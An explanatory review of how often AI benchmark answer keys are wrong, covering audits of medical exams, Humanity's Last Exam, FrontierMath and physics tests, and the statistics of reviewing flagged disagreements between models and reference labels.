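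Three physicians who co-wrote the paper then worked out 50 of the most disputed scores, in most cases without seeing either label. The physician's score matched the original label on 10 and the new one on 37. Flag precision was therefore 80% (40 of 50), but this covers only the largest disagreements, with one physician per item and no control sample. The five runs also come from one model and share its systematic errors, as do the eight candidates from Qwen3-8B.

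Ye, Tawfik and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, one on the original labels and one on the new ones. On the physicians' 50 items, the copy trained on the original labels had an accuracy of 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new labels 51.9%. The new labels therefore seem better for training, but the difference is largest on these items because the researchers chose ones where the two sets of labels disagreed.

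The nearest equivalent for exam questions is Truong and colleagues' review, in which two medical professionals checked 50 flagged MedQA questions. Those flags came from patterns in the models' scores, not from an AI auditor's objections to the answer keys.

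## Humanity's Last Exam: questions chosen because models failed them

Unlike the medical exams, which were written for people and later given to models, Humanity's Last Exam was designed to test models. It accepted a question only after leading models had failed it, so model failure had flagged every question in the exam. The share of questions with wrong keys is therefore, in effect, the flag precision of this screen after human reviewers removed some of the errors.

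The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, built the exam. According to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had the idea after a conversation with Elon Musk, who thought tests such as MMLU were too easy. The finished exam has 2,500 questions, about two-fifths of them in mathematics.

### How a question got in

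For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors wrote questions, each with an answer and a rationale explaining it. Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1, then tried each question. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could still pass if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed.

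Reviewers with graduate degrees then rated these questions and suggested improvements. In a second round, the organisers and other experts chose which to keep. The contributors of the 50 best questions won $5,000 each, and those of the next 500 won $500 each.

The first step selects for wrong keys because a model "fails" whenever its answer differs from the contributor's. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models missed 95% of those, about 2,000 of the 13,000 questions that got through would have wrong keys. The screen alone would have raised the share of wrong keys from 3% to 15%. This is a rough illustration, because one question could account for several attempts as its author reworded it. But a strict screen had a similar effect on ImageNet, raising the share of wrong labels from 11% to about 61%.

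The screen also gave contributors misleading feedback. A contributor who made a mistake in a derivation saw every model disagree with the key, which looked like success, while one who had a correct key but too easy a question had to try again. The prize also gave contributors a reason to write trick questions, in which the obvious answer is marked wrong.

The human review was a weak defence against such errors. Reviewers did not have to verify a rationale fully if doing so would take more than five minutes, and few people can check a research-level derivation that fast. Reviewers could reject a vague or trivial question, but they often had to accept the answer without fully checking it.

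After the first release, the makers filtered the questions again. Scale AI used models with web search to find questions that might be easy to look up. People then removed those whose answers they could find quickly, and some replacements came from a backup pool. This made the exam a better test of reasoning, but it probably also raised the share of wrong keys slightly, because the removed questions had keys with published support.

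### FutureHouse looks for the evidence

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agents on the exam's chemistry and biology questions and noticed errors. It then used an agent to look for published evidence for or against each answer and its rationale, and had experts in the two fields check a sample. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (bohaska, 2025) quotes FutureHouse's finding that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted the answers to 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the text-only questions in these subjects.

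FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentive to write questions that models fail. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed both the human and AI checks.

It can be hard to say what counts as an error. One exam question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter, and the listed answer is oganesson. Metacelsus quotes the question as an example of a "gotcha" in a forum thread named after the exam. Physicists first made oganesson in 2002, a few atoms at most, and it decays in about a millisecond. Calculations suggest that in bulk it would be a fairly reactive solid, so it may be neither noble nor a gas. Someone who counts only elements found in nature would answer radon.

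The question's author presumably knew all this and chose the year 2002 to make oganesson the answer. The reference answer follows from one reading of the question but conflicts with the usual meaning of its words, so it is closer to a disputed label than to a careless mistake. A count of label errors based on conflicts with the literature would probably still include it.

That standard can overcount or undercount errors. It may count an answer as wrong because one paper contradicts it, even if several others support it and a specialist knows that the one paper is wrong. It also leaves out false answers that no published evidence addresses. The experts assessed each answer together with its rationale, so a persuasive rationale could have led them to accept a wrong answer.

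### A lower estimate from the exam's makers

In a later version of their paper, Phan and colleagues reply with their own estimates of how often experts disagreed with the exam's answers.

| Review | Questions covered | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | chemistry and biology, text only | published evidence directly contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Exam makers | whole exam | experts disagree with the answer | 15.4% |
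| Exam makers | biology, chemistry and health | experts disagree with the answer | about 18% |
| Exam makers | biology, chemistry and health | at least one expert disagrees | 25% |

The lowest and highest figures are nearly 14 points apart. Restricting the makers' estimate to roughly the same subjects removes almost 3 points of the gap, and letting one dissenting reviewer decide removes another 7. The remaining 4 points could easily come from the different standards, the different reviewers or chance.

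A change in the counting rule can matter this much even when the reviewers are good. Suppose that 18% of keys are wrong, and that three reviewers work independently, each rejecting 90% of the wrong keys and 3% of the right ones. Counting the keys rejected by a majority would give an error rate of about 18%, while counting those rejected by at least one reviewer would give 25%. Almost all of the additional 7 points would be correct keys that one reviewer had misjudged, so the majority rule gives the better estimate in this example.

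The example fits the makers' figures, but it doesn't prove that their majority was right. A lone specialist can be right when most experts in a field share a mistaken belief, and questions at this level are often so narrow that only one reviewer may know the subject well. The physicians who checked MedQA had the same problem on a larger scale, since the share of questions they rejected nearly tripled when a majority could decide.

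Both groups also had an interest in the result. The makers were assessing their own exam, and FutureHouse promotes the idea that literature agents can check scientific claims. Even by the makers' lower figure, about one answer in seven is in doubt. The makers have since started HLE-Rolling, a version they can revise as people report problems.

### Checking and repairing all 2,500 questions

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) aimed to check the entire exam and repair what they could. They work at Alibaba, some on its Qwen team, whose models are among those they later scored.

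In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the rationale separately. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the answer key after allowing for differences in format. In-house experts then weighed the specialists' verdicts and the models' answers. They accepted a question unchanged only if they found no fault in its wording or answer and no serious risk of ambiguity, and 668 questions met that standard.

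In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the faulty questions. They fixed the wording first, then the solution, then the answer, and were not allowed to change what the question was meant to test. Models generated further repairs and helped check whether the repaired version gave a stable answer. The in-house experts then picked one version or combined several. This produced 1,143 repaired questions.

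The other 689 questions remain uncertain. For many of them, the uncertainty reflects the limits of the available reviewers as much as problems with the question. The team repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought it could judge correctness reliably. In engineering and the humanities, reviewers were uncertain about roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers that had not passed the first stage.

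More than 27% (668 of 2,500) of the exam's keys are correct, because many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the rationale, which does not affect scoring. Rationales were the least reliable part of the exam. Among the mathematics questions that failed the first stage, 66% had an invalid rationale and 37% an invalid answer, and the figures for biology and medicine are almost the same. One would expect this if the original reviewers seldom had time to work through the rationales.

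Some of the repairs correct clear mistakes. The original solution to a physics question about excitons (electrons bound to the gaps left by other electrons) confused three kinds of energy and gave a negative value for one that must be positive. A chemistry question about a complex of three proteins and three lipids gave molecular masses that could not add up to the stated total. With corrected masses, each lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which matches the known molecule cardiolipin.

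Another repair is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a fast "draft" model proposes the next word and a "target" model accepts or rejects it. The chance of acceptance is

r = min(1, P_target / P_draft),

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to the word. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect when the same model plays both parts. The probabilities are then equal, so r = 1, and Zhai and colleagues made this the answer. The original answer was "less than 1", because a graphics chip performs the two calculations slightly differently and rounding errors creep in. The new answer is right in theory, but an engineer who has run the test might well defend the old one. The repair also gives credit for the textbook answer, which the question's author had probably meant as the trap.

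### What the repairs did to the scores

Zhai and colleagues scored models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, averaging five attempts at each. The last column below is calculated from their other figures.

| Model | All questions, before → after | Changed questions, before → after | Unchanged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% | about 48% |
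| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% | about 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% | about 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% | about 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% | about 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% | about 24% |

Scores rose by roughly 7 to 10 points on the whole exam, and by 30 to 40 on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. The models' ranking stayed the same, except that one tie was broken. Qwen3-Max did not gain more than its rivals, so there is no sign that the researchers' choices favoured their own company's model.

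If scores on the untouched questions stayed the same, dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the changed questions gives the share of the exam that the team changed. For GPT-5.2 that share is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and most of the other models give the same result. So about a quarter of the text-only questions got a new wording or a new answer. This is well above the makers' 15.4%, partly because it counts corrections to notation faults that may not have misled anyone.

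Surprisingly, every model did better on the changed questions than on the unchanged ones after the repairs (last column). The difference is negligible for Gemini 3 Pro but large for weaker models such as Grok 4.1, which scored 43% on the changed questions and about 24% on the rest.

One possible explanation is the failure screen, which admitted only questions that the models of 2024 got wrong according to the key. An easy question could therefore enter the exam if its key was wrong. If this explanation is right, wrong keys made ordinary questions look like some of the hardest in the exam until someone corrected the keys.

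The repair process could produce the same pattern. Models supplied evidence in both stages, and an unsure expert may have settled on the answer several models gave. The new keys would then lean towards common model answers, including common mistakes. The team also left the uncertain questions as they were, which may have lowered scores on the unchanged part. Separating these explanations would require specialists who had seen neither the keys nor the models' answers to solve a sample of the repaired questions. Zhai and colleagues do not report such a test.

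### Confidence on faulty questions

The study also tests whether models are less confident when a question's wording is faulty. Each model stated its confidence in its answer, first on the original wording and then on the repaired one. On questions with faulty wording, every model's average confidence rose after the repair, by between 1.8 and 11.1 points, but across the whole exam it hardly changed.

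The models therefore seem to respond to missing conditions and contradictions. But a shift in confidence of a few points is much too small to identify individual faulty questions, since confidence surely varies far more between easy and hard questions.

Zhai and colleagues also link confidence to errors in the answer key, but a key that is merely wrong can't make a model less confident, because the model isn't shown the key. High confidence in a different answer is the useful sign of a wrong key, as in the text-classification study by Nahum and colleagues.

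Errors in the exam also largely explain why GPT-5.2 looked badly overconfident on the original questions. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points after the repairs, while its accuracy rose by 38 points. Nearly all of the improvement in calibration therefore came from marking more of its answers correct.

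### HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced the original exam with it in October 2026.

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

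Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 60%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, the highest in the comparison for a model whose developer plans to release its weights. On the original exam, the highest score in Scale AI's own tests was 46.4% as of 1 May 2026, according to Wikipedia. The models tested in October were newer, so the difference can't be attributed to cleaner questions.

Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt at each question, without tools, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The model writes its answer freely, and an AI judge decides whether it matches the key, so some grading errors are likely. With 1,000 questions, a score of 68% is uncertain by about 3 points either way from chance alone.

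The weaker scores on knowledge questions could mean that the questions are harder or that more of their answer keys are wrong. A reasoning question usually has a derivation that someone can check, while a knowledge question may rest on a single obscure source. A panel could start with the knowledge questions where Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra give the same answer and it differs from the key.

### Choosing questions that models and experts agree on

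Artificial Analysis does not explain how the makers picked the 1,000 questions. The obvious way to build a cleaner exam would be to keep only questions where both experts and strong models agree with the answer key. This would remove most wrong keys, but it can also favour the models used in the selection.

In a hypothetical example, two equally good models, A and B, each answer 500 of 1,000 sound questions correctly, including 350 that both get right. The table shows their scores on the questions left after the exam's makers remove those that model A answered correctly.

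| Questions kept | Number | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| those A answers correctly | 500 | 100% | 70% |
| those A answers incorrectly | 500 | 0% | 30% |

The last row shows the original exam's selection effect on a smaller scale. The models used to screen the exam's questions could later score only through lucky guesses or by answering differently on a second attempt, so their low scores at launch partly reflected the screening. Selecting questions by agreement would reverse the bias and inflate the scores of the models used in the selection.

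HLE-Diamond can't consist only of questions that today's leading models answer correctly, because those models would then score close to 100%. A milder bias toward such questions is still possible, for example if its makers used models to decide which questions deserved an expert's attention, or showed the experts the models' answers. The bias would be smaller if they used models from many developers and left the final decision to experts who had not seen the answers.

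Selection by agreement would also make the exam easier for every model. Along with questions that have wrong keys, it would discard the sound questions that no model can answer, which are the ones an exam like this is meant to collect.

Test makers also still select questions based on model failures. For the same index, Artificial Analysis uses 40 of the 70 research-level physics problems in CritPt v2, after dropping the 30 that seven leading models solved on all five attempts. Few of those 30 keys are likely to be wrong, because the models' answers matched them every time. If four of the 70 keys were wrong, all among the 40 kept, dropping the 30 would raise the error rate from about 6% to 10%. CritPt v2 includes revisions to the problems, which may have removed some of these errors.

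## Research mathematics and physics: when the model may know more than the reviewer

CritPt's problems are so specialised that few physicists can check any one of them. FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is hard to check for the same reason. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days.

### FrontierMath: one error in twenty, then two in five

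*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson, 2024) describes how more than 60 mathematicians contributed the test's first problems and expert reviewers checked every problem for mistakes and ambiguities. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can check, and the chance of guessing it correctly is less than 1%. Epoch then ordered second reviews of a random sample and found that about 1 in 20 problems needed correction.

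A notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a thorough human review. A month later it released a corrected version with 338 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), 42% of the original problems had errors.

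| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share corrected or removed | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 | 338 |

The gap between 5% and 42% is very unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch's 2024 announcement doesn't give the sample size, but suppose it was only 20 problems. If 42% of all problems had errors and the reviewers caught every one, they would have found at most one error about 3 times in 10,000. Epoch added problems after 2024, and the newer ones may have a higher error rate. Still, the early reviewers probably missed most of the errors in the problems they checked.

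Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), describes the errors as "small but critical". All models' scores rose on the corrected version, while their ranking stayed similar. The newsletter gives figures only for the new leader, Claude Fable 5, which scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Before the audit, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* had reported 50% and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. These are different models, so the corrections explain only part of the difference. But if every error in Tiers 1–3 made the recorded answer wrong, a model that solved all the problems correctly would have scored only 57% on the old version, close to GPT-5.4 Pro's 50%.

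### What Epoch has not published

Epoch doesn't say which models took part in the review. They may have solved the problems afresh, read the human solutions, or started from problems that other models had failed, so it is unclear whether low scores contributed to the flags. Epoch also doesn't say who the human reviewers were, whether they saw the AI's argument, how many flags they rejected, or whether they checked any unflagged problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes the June version as the result of human review, but in mid-November Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) still didn't describe that review.

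The published figures allow only a rough estimate of the flags' accuracy. The flags Epoch announced in May covered a third of the 350 problems, or about 117. The final count of faulty problems was 147, so those flags missed at least 30. If "most" of them were valid, their precision was between 50% and 100%, and their recall between 40% and 80%. The review was still running in May, so later flags may have caught some of the rest.

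Outsiders can't check the corrections either, because only 12 of the 338 problems are public. OpenAI, which funded the test, has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in the old Tiers 1–3, so its models may have learned some of the wrong answers. GPT-5.4 Pro scored higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has (52%) than on those whose solutions Epoch holds back (42%), but the reverse was true on Tier 4, and neither difference was statistically significant.

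Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch has since started auditing AI benchmarks more widely. An account of how it audited its own would help readers of those audits.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

The account of who conceded the errors is better for theoretical physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 research calculations from specialists, who often adapted a problem from one of their own recent papers by changing some of its conditions. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. To the researchers' knowledge, none of the answers was public at the time of the test.

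To avoid using an AI judge, the researchers gave every quantity a numerical value and compared the final numbers. With web search and code execution, GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of the 50 questions correctly, at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 46. Each model had only one run, so a second run might give slightly different totals.

Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions. After the specialists corrected their work, Astra's answer was right in every case. The one remaining miss was a problem that no model solved, which asks for a differential equation that reproduces a plotted curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution plays on the wording of the prompt.

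If "several" means three to five, Astra's disagreements with the reference had a flag precision of 75% to 83%. That is high for a single model, but there were very few flags. The account also describes rechecks only where Astra disagreed with the specialist. Those rechecks would miss any errors that Astra and the specialist shared, which are more likely because some specialists had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

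### Physics questions that one model always fails

In a larger audit at Yale, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had other specialists review such disputes. From four tests, they flagged questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong, and matched each question to a physicist who worked in its subfield. The physicist first checked the question and the reference solution. If both were sound, the physicist then decided whether the grader or the model was at fault.

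| Test | Flagged | Faulty question or reference | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| All four | 250 | 143 (57%) | 95 (38%) | 12 (5%) |

Only 12 of the 250 apparent failures were actual model errors. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, though, most of the flags came from scoring programs that failed to match equivalent formulas. One program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference was √6P/18, although the two are equal. Converting answers to numbers, as in TheoPhysEval, avoids this kind of error.

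Flagged questions from Humanity's Last Exam had the highest share of faults, 88%, though this includes questions with a missing assumption. The review had no control sample from the 104 physics questions that the model had answered correctly at least once. The physicists also reviewed questions from two other tests regardless of the model's score, and found faults in 30 of 50 (CMT-Benchmark) and 21 of 56 (CritPt). A random sample would therefore probably have turned up some of the 86 faults too.

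One of the CritPt problems shows how small a fault can be. It concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical magnet whose atoms sit on a lattice of hexagons, and asks for the lowest energy to three decimal places. The problem sets the strength of the interaction between neighbouring atoms to 1 but doesn't say what that 1 multiplies. Physicists describe an atom's spin either with Pauli matrices, σ, or with spin operators, S = σ/2. The energy depends on products for pairs of neighbours, and

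S × S = (σ/2) × (σ/2) = (σ × σ)/4.

A solver who uses S therefore gets exactly one quarter of the energy that a solver who uses σ gets. Even if both do every later step correctly, one will be marked wrong. The physicist who reviewed the problem added the missing formula, so it now has only one answer.

Such repairs can change scores a great deal. On CMT-Benchmark, the physicists repaired 29 questions and removed one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. The grading method did not change, so the rise came from the changes to the questions and answers.

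### Checking an answer that one could not have found

A reader who couldn't calculate the energy of the honeycomb magnet can still check the factor of four, and checks like this make it possible to confirm errors at this level. Suppose an answer key lists 8,051 as prime, and a model's output gives the factorization 83 × 97. Finding the factors takes some work, but anyone can multiply them and see that the key is wrong.

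Most research problems take longer to check, but the reviewer can still go through a derivation line by line or test a computation on a case with a known result. One TheoPhysEval problem asks for a program that calculates the structure of boron and magnesium atoms. Its prompt requires the solver to test the program first on a single-electron ion, whose energy levels are given by an exact formula. According to the prompt, several natural methods return plausible energies that are badly wrong and sometimes get worse as the calculation becomes finer. The test on the simpler ion would expose such an error, while rerunning the program would only reproduce it.

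A proof checker removes even more of the reviewer's work. If a proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, a program can verify every step. The reviewer doesn't have to understand the argument, but somebody still has to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. If the translation leaves out a condition, a flawless proof may answer a different question. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of the 68 problems in a newer test, FrontierMath Erdős, and warns that errors may remain.

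No calculation can settle questions that rest on expert judgement, such as which treatment a doctor should try next or whether "evidence" has its legal sense in a sentence about a jury. Even in mathematics, judging a whole proof is less clear-cut than checking a final answer. In First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems, referees accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that some proofs were borderline by this standard. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) started with 39 of the project's solutions to build a test for error-finding programs, then dropped one system's solutions and any on which the referees disagreed. That left 16 proofs, only 3 of them correct.

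### When the reviewer needs the model's argument

Reviewers may also find an error only because a model has shown them where to look. This is fine if the error is as plain as a wrong multiplication, but riskier if the model's argument runs to several pages, since the reviewer may accept a false step along with the true ones. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that language models rarely make surface mistakes, so a paper can read well and still contain a fundamental flaw that takes an expert a long time to find. Strong models do produce papers with such flaws. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI posted 722 AI-written mathematics papers and withdrew three of them for errors less than a day later.

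Ansari and colleagues describe a question on which GPT-5.6 Sol took an extra minus sign from a published paper in three of four attempts. The paper is correct, but it calculates a related quantity that has a different sign. A reviewer who looked up the paper would find the minus sign and might conclude that the reference answer was wrong.

Suppose models dispute 100 reference answers and are right about 60 of them. Suppose also that reviewers who work from the models' arguments accept all 60 but spot the flaw in only half of the other 40. They then reject 80 reference answers, 20 of which are correct. A second reviewer who reads the same arguments will probably miss many of the same flaws, so agreement between the two adds little evidence that the rejections are right.

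A derivation by someone who has seen neither the model's answer nor the reference is much stronger evidence. The answers in FrontierMath and TheoPhysEval are hard to guess, so two people who make different mistakes will almost never get the same answer. If the new answer matches the model's and not the reference, the reference is very probably wrong, unless both solvers relied on the same misleading source. *Physics* (2025), a set of university-level problems, used this check before release. Every problem was solved again without the reference answer, and comparing the two solutions led to corrections in 245 of the released problems. A separate final review removed another 75 problems with confirmed defects.

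TheoPhysEval relied instead on the specialists' own concessions. A specialist knows the calculation well and has some reason to defend it, so an admission of error is stronger evidence than a stranger's agreement with the model. But the specialist may also be busy, and may defer to a model that has been right about everything else. A concession is most convincing when it names the faulty step, because other physicists can then check that step. The K2-Horizon developers also use authors' admissions. They test how well models find errors in mathematics papers, using errors that mathematicians corrected in their own preprints, so the test's answers don't depend on the models being tested.

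The Yale physicists had no access to CritPt's official answers, so they derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol matched their answers on 82.6% of attempts at the 56 problems they covered, even before the physicists repaired any of the wording. Its published score on all 70 problems was 32.3%. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences in evaluation, but without the official answers nobody can tell how much came from the grading program and how much from wrong references. The agreement is strong evidence that the model was right, provided the physicists finished their derivations before they read the model's.

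## What a review panel can and cannot establish

A physicist who finishes a derivation before reading the model's derivation provides independent evidence about the reference answer. Few of the other reviews provide such independent evidence. In the table, precision is based on each study's own definition of a wrong label, and a dash marks missing evidence.

| Case | What raised the flag | Who judged the labels | Blind? | Unflagged items judged | Precision | Recall | After correction |
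|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues | confident learning | three authors and a data labeller | to the flags | 1,000, one per class | 41% | about 25% | ranking largely unchanged |
| ImageNet, Guo | all 66 classifiers miss | trained annotators | partly | all | 61% | 21% | ranking almost unchanged (on ImageNet-Hard) |
| TACRED | at least half of 49 models miss | linguists | yes | 427 easy ones | 50% | 25% to over 90% | average score up 8 points |
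| Factual consistency, Nahum and colleagues | two models' average disagrees | two authors | yes | none | 46% | – | second-placed model drops to eighth |
| Language inference, VariErr | GPT-4's 100 most suspect labels | the original annotators | to each other's names | all | 46% | 36% | – |
| Word senses | six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disagree | three lexicographers | partly | none | 58% | – | GPT-5.5 up 3.8 points |
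| MMLU | twelve models agree on another option | earlier reviewers, then the authors | earlier reviewers, to the models' answers | probably most, by the earlier reviewers | 49% to 100% | 40% | – |
| Seven datasets, Land and Bikel | stronger models miss more often | GPT-5.4 | no | all | 81% | 56% | – |
| Medical exams | all twelve models miss | two AI reviewers | to the models' answers | 60 easy ones | 61% (18% for wrong or outdated keys) | 13% or less on MedQA | one tie broken |
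| Humanity's Last Exam | all screening models fail | several expert teams | – | none exist | 15% to 29% | – | one tie broken |
| FrontierMath | AI-assisted review | Epoch AI | – | – | 50% to 100% | 40% to 80% | ranking similar |
| Physics tests | one model fails every attempt | specialist physicists | no | none | 57% | – | – |

In six of the rows where people judged the flags, precision is between 41% and 58%. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the studies differ in base error rate and in what they count as wrong. A stricter definition lowers the first ImageNet figure to 28% and the word-sense figure to at most 34%. The higher figures for MMLU depend on the authors' own verdicts, and Land and Bikel's 81% depends on an AI judge.

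Recall figures exist only where someone also judged unflagged items, except for FrontierMath, where the estimate comes from published totals. Excluding the two wide ranges, none of these figures is above 56%.

### Errors that raise no flag

Nearly all these rules flag an item only when models disagree with its label. If the label is wrong and the models give the same wrong answer, nobody reviews the item.

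Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items with two possible labels, such as "consistent" and "inconsistent". The reference is wrong on 50 items and the model on 100, including 30 items on which both are wrong.

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 880 | 20 |
| Model wrong | 70 | 30 |

Suppose a model matches the reference labels on 910 of 1,000 items, 880 that both get right and 30 that both get wrong, so it scores 91%. A panel that makes no mistakes then reviews the 90 disagreements. It corrects 20 labels in the model's favour and upholds the other 70, which raises the score to 93%. The model's true accuracy is 90%, so the correction has moved the score further from the truth. The panel reviewed only disagreements, so the 30 shared errors remain in the labels and the model's wrong answers on those items still count as correct.

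When there are only two possible labels, a perfect review of the disagreements always leaves the score too high by exactly the number of errors the model and the reference share. Before the review, shared errors raise the score and errors made only by the reference lower it, so the two partly cancel (here, +30 and −20). The review removes only the errors that lower the score, so it brings the score closer to the truth only if it finds more than two-thirds of the wrong labels. In this example, it finds 20 of 50.

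When there are more than two answer options, the model and the reference can both be wrong but disagree, which flags the item for review. But they often make the same error. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 predicts the wrong reference label for 41% of the mislabeled images, or about 4.5% of all images. Even if reviewers corrected every wrong label where ResNet-50 disagreed with the reference, its score would still be about 4.5 percentage points too high.

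Real panels also make mistakes. If this one wrongly sides with the model on 7 of the 70 disagreements where the reference was right, the score rises to 93.7%.

A panel that tossed a coin would help the model even more, siding with it on about 45 of the 90 disagreements for a score of 95.5%. A review limited to disagreements can only raise agreement, so a higher score afterwards is no evidence that the corrections are right. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the same point about medical tests in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Strict rescoring of ImageNet-Hard, by contrast, could also lower scores, because annotators had relabelled the pictures that models got "right" as well.

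A careful review of disagreements establishes whether the model or the reference is right more often. In the example, the model is right on 20 of them and the reference on 70, so the reference has 50 more correct answers. That difference is exact because the other 910 items count equally for both. But the review can't establish the ratio of the two error rates. The model makes 3.5 times as many errors as the reference among the disagreements, but only twice as many over the whole dataset.

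The same reasoning suggests a way to compare two models with less reviewing. When both give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, whatever the label. A panel could therefore ignore the labels and judge only the items on which the models differ. If its verdicts are correct, they show which model is better and by how many items. The panel's work grows quickly with the number of models, so this method is better suited to comparing two top models with similar scores than to ranking many.

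### Reviewers who have seen the model's answer

These studies leave unclear how often reviewers side with a model because they have seen its answer. The ImageNet crowd workers, who could see the model's answer, rejected more of the flagged labels than the authors did, but they also worked much faster. The MedQA physicians agreed more once they had seen the answer key, but seeing a key can also remind people of something they had overlooked.

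An experiment can separate these explanations by showing reviewers some answers that the researchers know to be wrong. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, did this. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan first scored 12 videos on 10 aspects of teaching without seeing any AI scores. In a second round, they saw an AI score and a written reason for it alongside each of their ratings, recorded how far they agreed with it, and could change their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI scores with deliberate errors, so an expert who moved towards one of those scores can't have done so because the AI was right.

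A review panel for labels could also be tested with planted wrong answers. If reviewers accept 2% of them when working alone and 12% when the answers are attributed to a model, the difference is a direct estimate of the model's influence. The planted answers would need good supporting arguments, since reviewers would probably reject careless ones easily.

Reviewers may get the model's answer from a chatbot even when the panel hides it from them. Nahum and colleagues note that crowd workers increasingly rely on language models when they label data. A reviewer who does this may repeat the mistake that caused the flag, and two reviewers who ask the same chatbot will seem to confirm each other.

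### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers faced the same problem in the 1990s when they compared new laboratory tests with older, imperfect ones. Many used discrepant analysis. They gave every patient both tests, then gave a third test, the resolver, only to patients whose first two results disagreed. In February 1998 the FDA called a joint meeting of four of its expert panels to discuss the method, and its 2007 guidance advises against the method.

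The guidance explains the problem with an invented study of 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition.

| New test | Older test | Patients | Patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 40 | 39 |
| positive | negative | 5 | 5 |
| negative | positive | 4 | 1 |
| negative | negative | 171 | 6 |

The new test finds 44 of the 51 patients with the condition, a sensitivity of 86%. If the researchers use a perfect resolver for the nine disagreements and assume that the two tests are right whenever they agree, they count 46 patients with the condition. The new test found 45 of these, so its sensitivity appears to be 98%. The six patients whom both tests missed count as healthy. Overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, although the new test is right for only 96.4% of the patients.

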